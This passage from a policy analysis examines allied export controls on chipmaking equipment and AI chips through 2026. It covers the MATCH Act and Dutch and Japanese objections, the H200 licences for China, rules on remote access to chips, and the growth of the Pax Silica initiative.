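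The Defence Committee thinks political attention matters as much as formal ties. In a report quoted by UK Defence Journal, it warned that British leadership had faded and that only the prime minister could prevent "a drift into bureaucratic obscurity". Most of the optimism comes from people inside the programme. Lovegrove told an industry conference in April 2026 that speculation about the future of AUKUS was over, according to Shephard Media's *AUKUS settles into steadier waters as industrial pathways widen*. A US admiral said in November that parts of the programme were ahead of schedule, but did not say which.

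The Quad has no comparable treaty, shared base or joint purchase. India was due to host the Quad leaders' summit in 2025, but the year ended without one after a dispute with Washington over tariffs. The four foreign ministers still met twice that year. The missed summit may have had causes other than the Quad's loose structure, since India, unlike Australia and Japan, is not a treaty ally of the United States. Still, a quarrel between two members could delay a Quad summit with little harm to either, whereas stopping AUKUS would disrupt shipyards, training and a navy's plans to replace its fleet.

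### What AUKUS can and cannot do for AI

AUKUS has no mandate over civilian frontier AI safety. Defence ministers direct it, its AI group works on military systems, and the ministers' May 2026 statement does not mention testing commercial models or regulating the companies that build them. The members could extend the mandate, but they would have to involve other ministries and would still leave out most of the countries that use the models.

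The trade exemption is more relevant to AI policy because it shows that a small group can get its members to change their laws. However, the three members were long-standing intelligence partners, which made success more likely, and one success doesn't show how often other groups would manage it. Industry also had a reason to support the AUKUS reforms, because they let defence companies sell more to one another. Controls on chipmaking equipment instead require companies to give up sales, often in their largest market.

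## Allied controls on chipmaking equipment since 2022

Export controls on chipmaking equipment for China work only if the main suppliers, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, all apply them. The United States acted first, in October 2022, without a commitment from either ally. Since then it has tried persuasion, rules that apply to foreign firms, and exemptions for allies that cooperate. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would also set a deadline for the allies.

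### From the first US rules to the exemptions of December 2024

The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, when it blocked the first sale at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. The best of these are immersion machines, which print finer patterns because a layer of purified water sits between the lens and the silicon wafer.

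The US rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to supply equipment for making advanced chips in China, and required American citizens and companies to get one before helping with such production in any other way. Before then, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Chinese firms had obtained controlled American equipment and spare parts without a licence through partners in other countries. Washington used the foreign direct product rule to close this loophole, at least in theory. But ASML and Japanese toolmakers could still sell their own machines to China. An American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

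In January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands met in Washington and reportedly agreed to restrict exports of lithography machines above certain performance thresholds. They did not publish the terms. Japan then began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines.

The Dutch rules left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States claimed the right to license their sale to advanced Chinese plants because the machines contain American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for both models, and ASML has since applied to it instead of to the US government.

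| Allied step | Date | Time since the first US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding among the three | January 2023 | About 3 months |
| Japan's rules take effect | July 2023 | 9 months |
| First Dutch rules take effect | September 2023 | 11 months |
| Dutch licensing of the two older models | September 2024 | 23 months |

On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence. It also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. The rule counted a chip as American if its manufacturer had used American machines, which CSIS concludes effectively includes every chip in the world. The rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands because both countries had their own controls, but it did not exempt equipment from South Korea or Taiwan. As with the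 controls on Russia, a government that adopted similar rules could continue to license its own industry's exports.

### What China bought in the meantime

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, says the slow Dutch response gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. They had the full two years only for older immersion machines, because the Netherlands began requiring export licences for the more advanced ones in 2023.

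Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. More than half of them therefore arrived after the first Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. The allies had either left these machines out of their rules or granted licences for them, so acting faster in 2023 would not have stopped the sales without broader rules as well.

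Some Chinese firms were probably stocking up before the next restriction, but China was also building many plants for older kinds of chip, and these sales figures do not distinguish between the two reasons for buying. China's share of ASML's sales would also rise if its own purchases stayed the same and customers elsewhere bought less.

### What the allies had the legal power to do

CSIS found that most allied governments could restrict additional goods under their existing laws but had few of the other powers that the United States uses for its own controls.

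| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can add items alone and apply them to one country | Can add items alone, but generally not for China only |
| Named buyers | Entity List | EU states must use sanctions law; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower lists |
| Intended use | Includes making advanced chips | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
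| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

The European Union cannot order its members to control chip technology, but Article 9 of its 2021 export control regulation lets each member restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The Dutch government cited this article in its rules of June 2023. Japan imposed its controls under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949.

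Since both countries could act under existing laws, CSIS concludes that a lack of authority cannot by itself explain why the allies' controls remained weaker. It also points to their limited enforcement capacity and their willingness to act. China gave them reasons to hesitate. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that siding with Washington would have consequences and that China would not "just swallow this".

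The legal differences still limit the form that allied controls can take. Japan's list of restricted buyers, for example, covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. To block sales to an ordinary Chinese chipmaker, Japan would have to control the equipment itself or change its law.

### How much the older machines can produce

A DUV machine cannot print the finest features of an advanced chip in one exposure. Chipmakers can get around this by exposing the same layer two, three or four times with different patterns, a method called multi-patterning. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, used it to make the 7-nanometre-generation chips it sold in 2022 without any EUV machines.

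In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute estimated how many wafers China could process with the method. ASML shipped 129 machines of its most capable immersion type worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales that year, which suggests they received about 90 of these machines, worth $5–7 billion. Most of the machines can each expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if run without stopping. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which must be repeated. The institute concludes that the 90 machines could support several million wafers.

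A rough calculation can check this result. The 90 machines could make about 216 million exposures a year. Doing 12 of the 80 steps two to four times each requires 92 to 116 exposures per wafer, so the machines could process about 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year if they did every step. They could process more if simpler machines handled the less demanding layers. But real output would be well below this maximum, because machines stop for maintenance and their owners also use them for memory and older chips.

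The institute also expects China's whole fleet to be able to produce the 1.6 million chips, or dies, that Huawei wants for its AI processors in 2026. This claim is easier to defend, because if a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 20% of them work, Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers, a small fraction of what the machines could process. This implies that China's output depends more on other constraints, such as memory supply and the packaging of finished processors, which the institute also lists as bottlenecks. The institute puts China's current production at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led industry.

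Other analysts are less worried about the older machines. Hindustan Times reports that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable with this approach, compared with the usual 80%. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot make chip features any smaller with the tools they have. The institute, by contrast, says SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process, which would cost 40–50% more than the equivalent from Taiwan's TSMC. If Dai is right, more machines would let China make more current-generation chips but not better ones. That would still help Chinese AI developers, who are short of computing power.

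### What the MATCH Act would require

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allied suppliers to adopt the American restrictions. They introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. The House sponsor then proposed a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee meeting on 22 April.

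| | First House bill | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at restricted plants | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused | Licence, no policy of refusal |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The Commerce and State Departments would first list the equipment to control. A machine would qualify if the United States can claim jurisdiction over it and no country of concern, such as China, makes a comparable one in large enough numbers. The Senate bill sets that threshold at 75% of demand from all such countries. It also names some equipment that must be on the list, including all DUV immersion machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. The House substitute instead refers to entries in the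 existing US control list. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the House amendment dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools but kept the ban on DUV lithography.

Listed equipment could not normally go anywhere in China, except to existing plants owned by non-Chinese companies, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an. A second restriction would cover particular plants and apply to anything the United States can control, including ordinary tools and parts. The Senate bill would apply it to Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, to any facility of SMIC, Huawei or three other named chipmakers, and to all Chinese toolmakers. According to Tom's Hardware, officials currently have to assess each subsidiary of a listed company individually, so a new subsidiary can escape the rules for a while.

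The definition of servicing covers installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. China's existing machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on sales alone would affect them slowly, but without ASML's maintenance their production would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

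**Deadline and waiver.** American officials would have to start negotiating with the allies immediately. They could extend the deadline once, if they certified that the ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps and that the delay served US national security despite the risk of stockpiling. With the full extension, an ally would have 240 days under the Senate bill and 300 under the substitute. After the January 2023 understanding, the Dutch government took about five months to publish its rules and two more to bring them into force. A 150-day deadline would therefore be tight even for a government that agreed from the start.

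If an ally did not align its controls with the American ones, the Commerce Department would extend the American restrictions to equipment from that ally's territory, either directly or by controlling essential American components. ASML is exposed to the second method because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California. The Senate bill requires officials to certify first that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. The House versions require only a list of the countries that have not complied. An ally could have the restrictions lifted by adopting controls with the same practical effect, but if it then weakened those controls, the United States would have to reimpose the restrictions within 60 days.

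The phrase "same practical effect" is important for allies whose laws do not allow a ban on one country, because they could require licences to export a type of machine to any country and then refuse them for China.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that current controls are easy to evade and unfair to American firms. The office of one Senate sponsor, Pete Ricketts (2026), calls them a "patchwork" that China bypasses with front companies, and says US restrictions are stricter than those of close allies. For example, an American engineer needs a US licence to help an advanced Chinese plant, while a Dutch engineer doing similar work may not.

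Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own advanced chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. His colleague John Moolenaar told a Dutch newspaper that China would eventually use ASML's machines to build an industry that pushes ASML out of the market.

### Objections from the Netherlands, the EU and ASML

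The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding which sales are allowed. In November 2026 it called the extraterritorial provisions of the proposed MATCH Act "unacceptable" and said it preferred to judge each sale individually. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

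Other European governments supported the Dutch. On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. He also said European controls were effective, with no leakage. His claim may be true of illegal sales, but the sponsors are mostly worried about legal ones. France said all EU instruments remained available, though it would not "react impulsively" (Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*).

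China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. IO+ gives 33% for 2025, possibly because that figure counts only machines, not servicing. IO+ also reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, ASML would lose about €4.7 billion in revenue. Yet the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is $1–1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost machine sales.

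The net cost could be lower if ASML can sell to other customers. In October the company said its planned production would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*. But some of the shortage may be in EUV machines, which China cannot buy anyway, and new customers would not replace the income from servicing machines in China.

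ASML also argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing tools. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. This fits ASML's argument, but China was subsidising its toolmakers before 2022, and nobody knows how fast they would have grown without the controls. Moolenaar expects China to replace foreign suppliers in any case. If he is right, continued sales would bring ASML a few more years of revenue and give China more machines in the meantime.

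A ban on servicing could help China learn how the machines work. One lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that a Chinese firm could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Companies that obey the American rules could also face heavy penalties in China, which adopted decrees in 2026 against breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

### Japan and Germany

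Japan has as much reason to worry as the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and Chinese chipmakers also use Nikon's immersion machines. Park (2026) recalls in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the 2023 controls were controversial in Tokyo, where some politicians and business leaders feared provoking China. Yet, unlike the Dutch, the Japanese government does not appear to have campaigned publicly against the MATCH Act. It may be negotiating in private, or leaving the Dutch to bear the diplomatic consequences of opposing Washington.

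ASML buys the optics for its lithography machines from the German company Zeiss, though Germany makes no complete machines of this kind. The bill counts countries that make essential components as supplier countries, and the House substitute specifically mentions optics and lasers. Germany could therefore face the same deadline as the Netherlands. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, has warned that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology. The German government has been less outspoken.

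### The bill's position in early December 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act gained support that month amid doubts about how well Washington was policing chip sales to China. On 12 November, it says, three House committee chairmen called for Congress to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the annual defence package. He was the last of the leaders whose approval was needed. Eastland reports that the package will also include two bills on AI chips, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act is now likely to become law.

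Like the House substitute, the version in the package requires companies to get American permission to service restricted machines but does not ban servicing outright. This is a significant concession to ASML, but its value depends on how often Washington grants permission. The final text had not appeared by 4 December. Hindustan Times reports that allies will get eight months to comply, which matches the 240 days in the House substitute.

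The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. The summit may be one of his last chances to change the bill, since the White House usually lobbies for final adjustments while the two chambers reconcile their versions of the defence act.

### Whether compensation would bring the allies along

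Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls if it wants allied cooperation to last. Collective action theory similarly predicts that a supplier that values a control less than the sales it gives up will need a payment or a penalty to cooperate.

Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls in 2023, although Washington announced no compensation for their companies. The controls cost ASML little at the time, because it could still sell older machines and its Chinese business grew. They therefore show that allies will accept a cheap restriction without compensation, but leave open whether they would accept an expensive one.

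The MATCH Act would cost the allies much more, and they are resisting it, as Park would expect. However, even a generous payment from Washington might not overcome the Dutch objection to extraterritorial control, because the Dutch government insists on making its own licensing decisions. The Senate bill calls for "positive incentives" but does not specify or fund any, so nobody yet knows what price the Dutch would accept.

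Park's argument is more persuasive about fairness among the allies. In 2026 the US government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Dutch critics could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales while Nvidia and the US Treasury profited from selling to China. Nvidia has since stopped selling its licensed H200 chips in China, which weakens the complaint. American toolmakers also gave up Chinese sales from October 2022, months before their foreign rivals had to, and received no compensation from the allies.

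The United States can compensate allies with exemptions instead of cash, as it did in December 2024 when it freed Dutch and Japanese companies from American licensing as long as their own governments kept suitable controls. Washington gives up almost nothing by doing this, but the exemptions are valuable only if the allies trust them to last. The House substitute lists removing such exemptions among the ways to put pressure on allies that do not align.

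### What agreement achieved and what pressure achieved

The effects of agreement and US pressure are hard to separate, because the United States could have used extraterritorial rules at any time and its allies knew this. The clearest result of agreement is that, within eleven months of the January 2023 understanding, Dutch and Japanese officials were enforcing licensing rules under their own laws. The understanding also gave each government some assurance that the others would act.

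American pressure led the Netherlands to restrict exports of EUV machines in 2019, and the restriction has now lasted seven years, probably because no rival could take the business. American pressure also brought the two older immersion models under control. The Dutch government took over licensing for those models in September 2024. This mainly changed which government decided, which appears to have mattered a great deal to the Dutch.

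By early December 2026 the threat of the MATCH Act had not persuaded the allies to adopt broader controls. Several European governments had united against the bill, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had campaigned against it during a visit to Beijing. There he and his Chinese counterpart issued a declaration reaffirming the importance of consultations between their countries on export controls. The allies might still give way once a deadline is running. Any controls they passed themselves would remain in force even if the American law expired after five years.

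## Controls on AI chips and cloud access, and the growth of Pax Silica

The United States needs the help of the Netherlands and Japan to control chipmaking equipment, but it can restrict the best AI chips at their source almost alone, because American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design them. Controlling the chips after the first sale is harder, because many countries import them, resell them, host them in data centres or rent out time on them, and a buyer who cannot get computing power in one country can try another.

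The countries that matter to chip controls can also change quickly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. The article links this to new data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers. The rules barred Chinese companies from buying the chips but did not clearly forbid them to rent chips in a third country.

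### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier, the United States and 18 close partners such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could have bought chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused licences. Most countries fell in between and would have faced limits on the total computing power each could import. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it.

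The top tier had about as many countries as CoCom at its largest, but the United States alone chose them. Israel and Singapore, which later helped found Pax Silica, were in the middle tier.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the rule provides no evidence on whether a three-tier system would have worked. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one, and in the meantime it promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software.

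### Nvidia's H200 and the Chinese market

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a data-centre chip now two generations behind the company's newest. Until then, US officials had normally refused such sales. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January lets them decide case by case whether to allow sales of chips below certain limits for processing performance and memory speed.

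The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch. H200s that enter the United States on the way to China face a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government apparently collects its quarter of the proceeds through this tariff.

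The January rule kept the policy of normally refusing permission for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company could therefore get permission more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on licenses to export AI chips to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers asked to sell 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about 26% (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Of these, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). The Pentagon now lists all four as companies linked to China's military, although only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. Commerce refused most of Alibaba's request, approving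 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*).

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. In July a Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but it has not explained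 why.

China's import limits, which are meant to favour domestic processors, kept out many chips that the United States was willing to sell. The US export approvals still matter to allies because they show which sales Washington will allow while it asks others to refuse them.

### Renting chips in third countries

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, replaced the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on applications case by case.

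Even after the sale, a data centre that bought chips to serve other customers needs a licence before it starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company. Operators that already had such customers when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what to show people.

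Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, a measure the EU also uses in its chip controls. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator using newer chips would reach the threshold with fewer of them. The total covers linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Alibaba's approved purchase of 75,000 H200s is about 100 times the threshold. Both the purchase and the rental need a licence, so the two rules are consistent, but the bureau is watching rentals much smaller than the sales it has approved.

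The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. Club theory suggests that such threats can work when the target has no good alternative supplier, which is still largely the case for the most advanced AI chips.

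The bureau's legal authority over rented computing is in doubt. It used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it that authority. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that the House has passed this bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but that it is not yet law. The bureau now also claims that renting out chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review mocks and Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A court ruling against the bureau's view of its powers would probably endanger the controls on rented computing more than those on shipments to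 the five countries.

The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between US agencies.

**Enforcement abroad.** A data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers. If it refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But US officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's help. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls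 in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how the US Bureau of Industry and Security chose the five countries and whether it has the capacity to enforce the rule.

### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

Two bills in the annual defence package would tighten the controls further. The package, which also contains the MATCH Act, was not yet law on 4 December.

As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip sales to China. Congress could then block a sale with a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January. Because a president can veto a joint resolution, lawmakers would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president supported. They would still learn of the sale before it was approved, whereas the H200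 figures became public months after the approvals.

The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms for exported chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as tagging every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to" (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Semiconductor Industry Association warns that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". If they worked, fewer governments would have to cooperate, because a chip's manufacturer could provide information that now comes from customs services and data-centre operators in many countries.

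In Townhall's opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress repeats the industry's warning about export controls. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip customers to turn away from American products too. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning about restrictions that others can avoid. But China limited imports of the H200 even after Washington allowed them, so American controls cannot account for all of Huawei's growth.

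### How many chips are diverted

Estimates of illegal diversion are very uncertain because the people involved hide their sales. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on indirect evidence such as reported cases.

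Import figures cannot replace estimates of chip diversion. Malaysia may import more chips than its own companies need, but foreign customers may be using the extra chips there lawfully. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are also not diverted in the ordinary sense, because they stay in the buyer's data centre.

The median estimate for 2024 is less than a sixth of the number of chips that the Commerce Department approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The two figures cover different periods and possibly different chips, and many approved chips were never delivered. Still, a government's licensing decisions could affect China's supply more than considerably tighter enforcement would.

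### Who joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica gives the United States a diplomatic forum for dealing with the countries that make, move and host chips. It began in Washington on 12 December 2025, but accounts differ on who signed its declaration that day. ITIF counts seven founders, including the United Kingdom and Israel. Heidlage and Kolluru, in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, list the United Kingdom but say that Israel, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part without signing. VOA (2026) includes Israel but not the United Kingdom, while NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* counts the Netherlands and the Emirates as signatories.

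Some of these accounts are probably wrong about which countries signed and which only attended. MeriTalk reported that the State Department counted both Israel and the United Kingdom as signatories by 12 January 2026, when Qatar became the eighth country to join.

Taiwan attended the launch only as an observer, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips. Heidlage and Kolluru's sources say that two founding members asked to limit its role.

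Pax Silica's largest expansion came at a summit in June 2026. The European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece signed that week, along with several countries in Latin America and Central Asia. Sweden and Finland had already joined. Reports of the new total ranged from 22, in Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), to 24, in XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. ITIF counted 25 by August.

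The dispute over ASML continued after the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. The Dutch trade minister announced the membership during a visit to Washington, where he also lobbied against the MATCH Act, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

### The San Francisco Declaration

The seven founders signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and Germany did not sign, nor did any other member of the European Union.

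The text in Tulsa Today describes two things that the signatories want to protect. The first is sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or too much economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as the ports, energy systems and communications on which AI supply chains depend. The State Department's accompanying note proposes five working groups:

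- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The declaration is weaker than the commitment to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfer that Business Today reported. Its signatories declare a "common understanding", call protection a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups, but the text sets no deadline for these groups. The signatories do not have to adopt a list of controlled goods, refuse any sale, consult one another about licences or report what they have done.

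The declaration and the November chip rule both use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents used "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the change to Executive Order 14434. A footnote to the declaration explains that for some participants the phrase means artificial intelligence. An "SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and the new wording does not refer to superintelligence in the sense that researchers use.

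### The organisers' case and the critics

Jacob Helberg, the head of Pax Silica, wants it to be more agile than the G7 or the G20. According to XYZ, he also presents it as an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which stresses "digital sovereignty". He thinks this idea encourages countries to spend money on duplicate systems. After the San Francisco signing, he said partners could use their shared definitions to exchange information about where supply chains need more suppliers. That is a modest benefit, but CoCom's history suggests that information about other members can help governments keep to a common policy.

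Funding for Pax Silica is uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. The discrepancy may be clerical, and the article says it does not prove the money was unavailable.

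Some European critics object to depending on the United States. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Euronews, says French sceptics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The European Commission replied that the declaration is not legally binding and will not interfere with the EU's own decisions. This reply addresses the fear of losing control, but it also confirms that the declaration cannot compel enforcement.

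The American licences for China are a more serious problem for the organisers. Heidlage and Kolluru note that Pax Silica began in the same week that President Trump announced the H200 decision. Washington was asking its partners to protect sensitive technology while it prepared to allow the sale of some of it to China, the country that most concerned them. Defenders of the licences argue that American chips keep China dependent on American technology. Even if they are right, the Dutch or Japanese government could make the same argument for its own exports.

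### Whether more members meant shallower duties

Pax Silica now has three texts with different numbers of signatories, which allows a rough test of the prediction that shared commitments weaken as a group grows.

| Text | Signatories | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Non-binding cooperation on AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Growth-friendly AI policy in preference to strict regulation |
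| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Shared definitions and a plan for working groups |

Pax Silica's founding declaration was already non-binding when it had seven signatories, so growth did not dilute its duties. Those weak duties probably made the growth possible, since the Netherlands could sign without changing its position on ASML. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended starting with demanding rules and admitting others on those terms, but Pax Silica's founders recruited members first and left the demanding rules for later.

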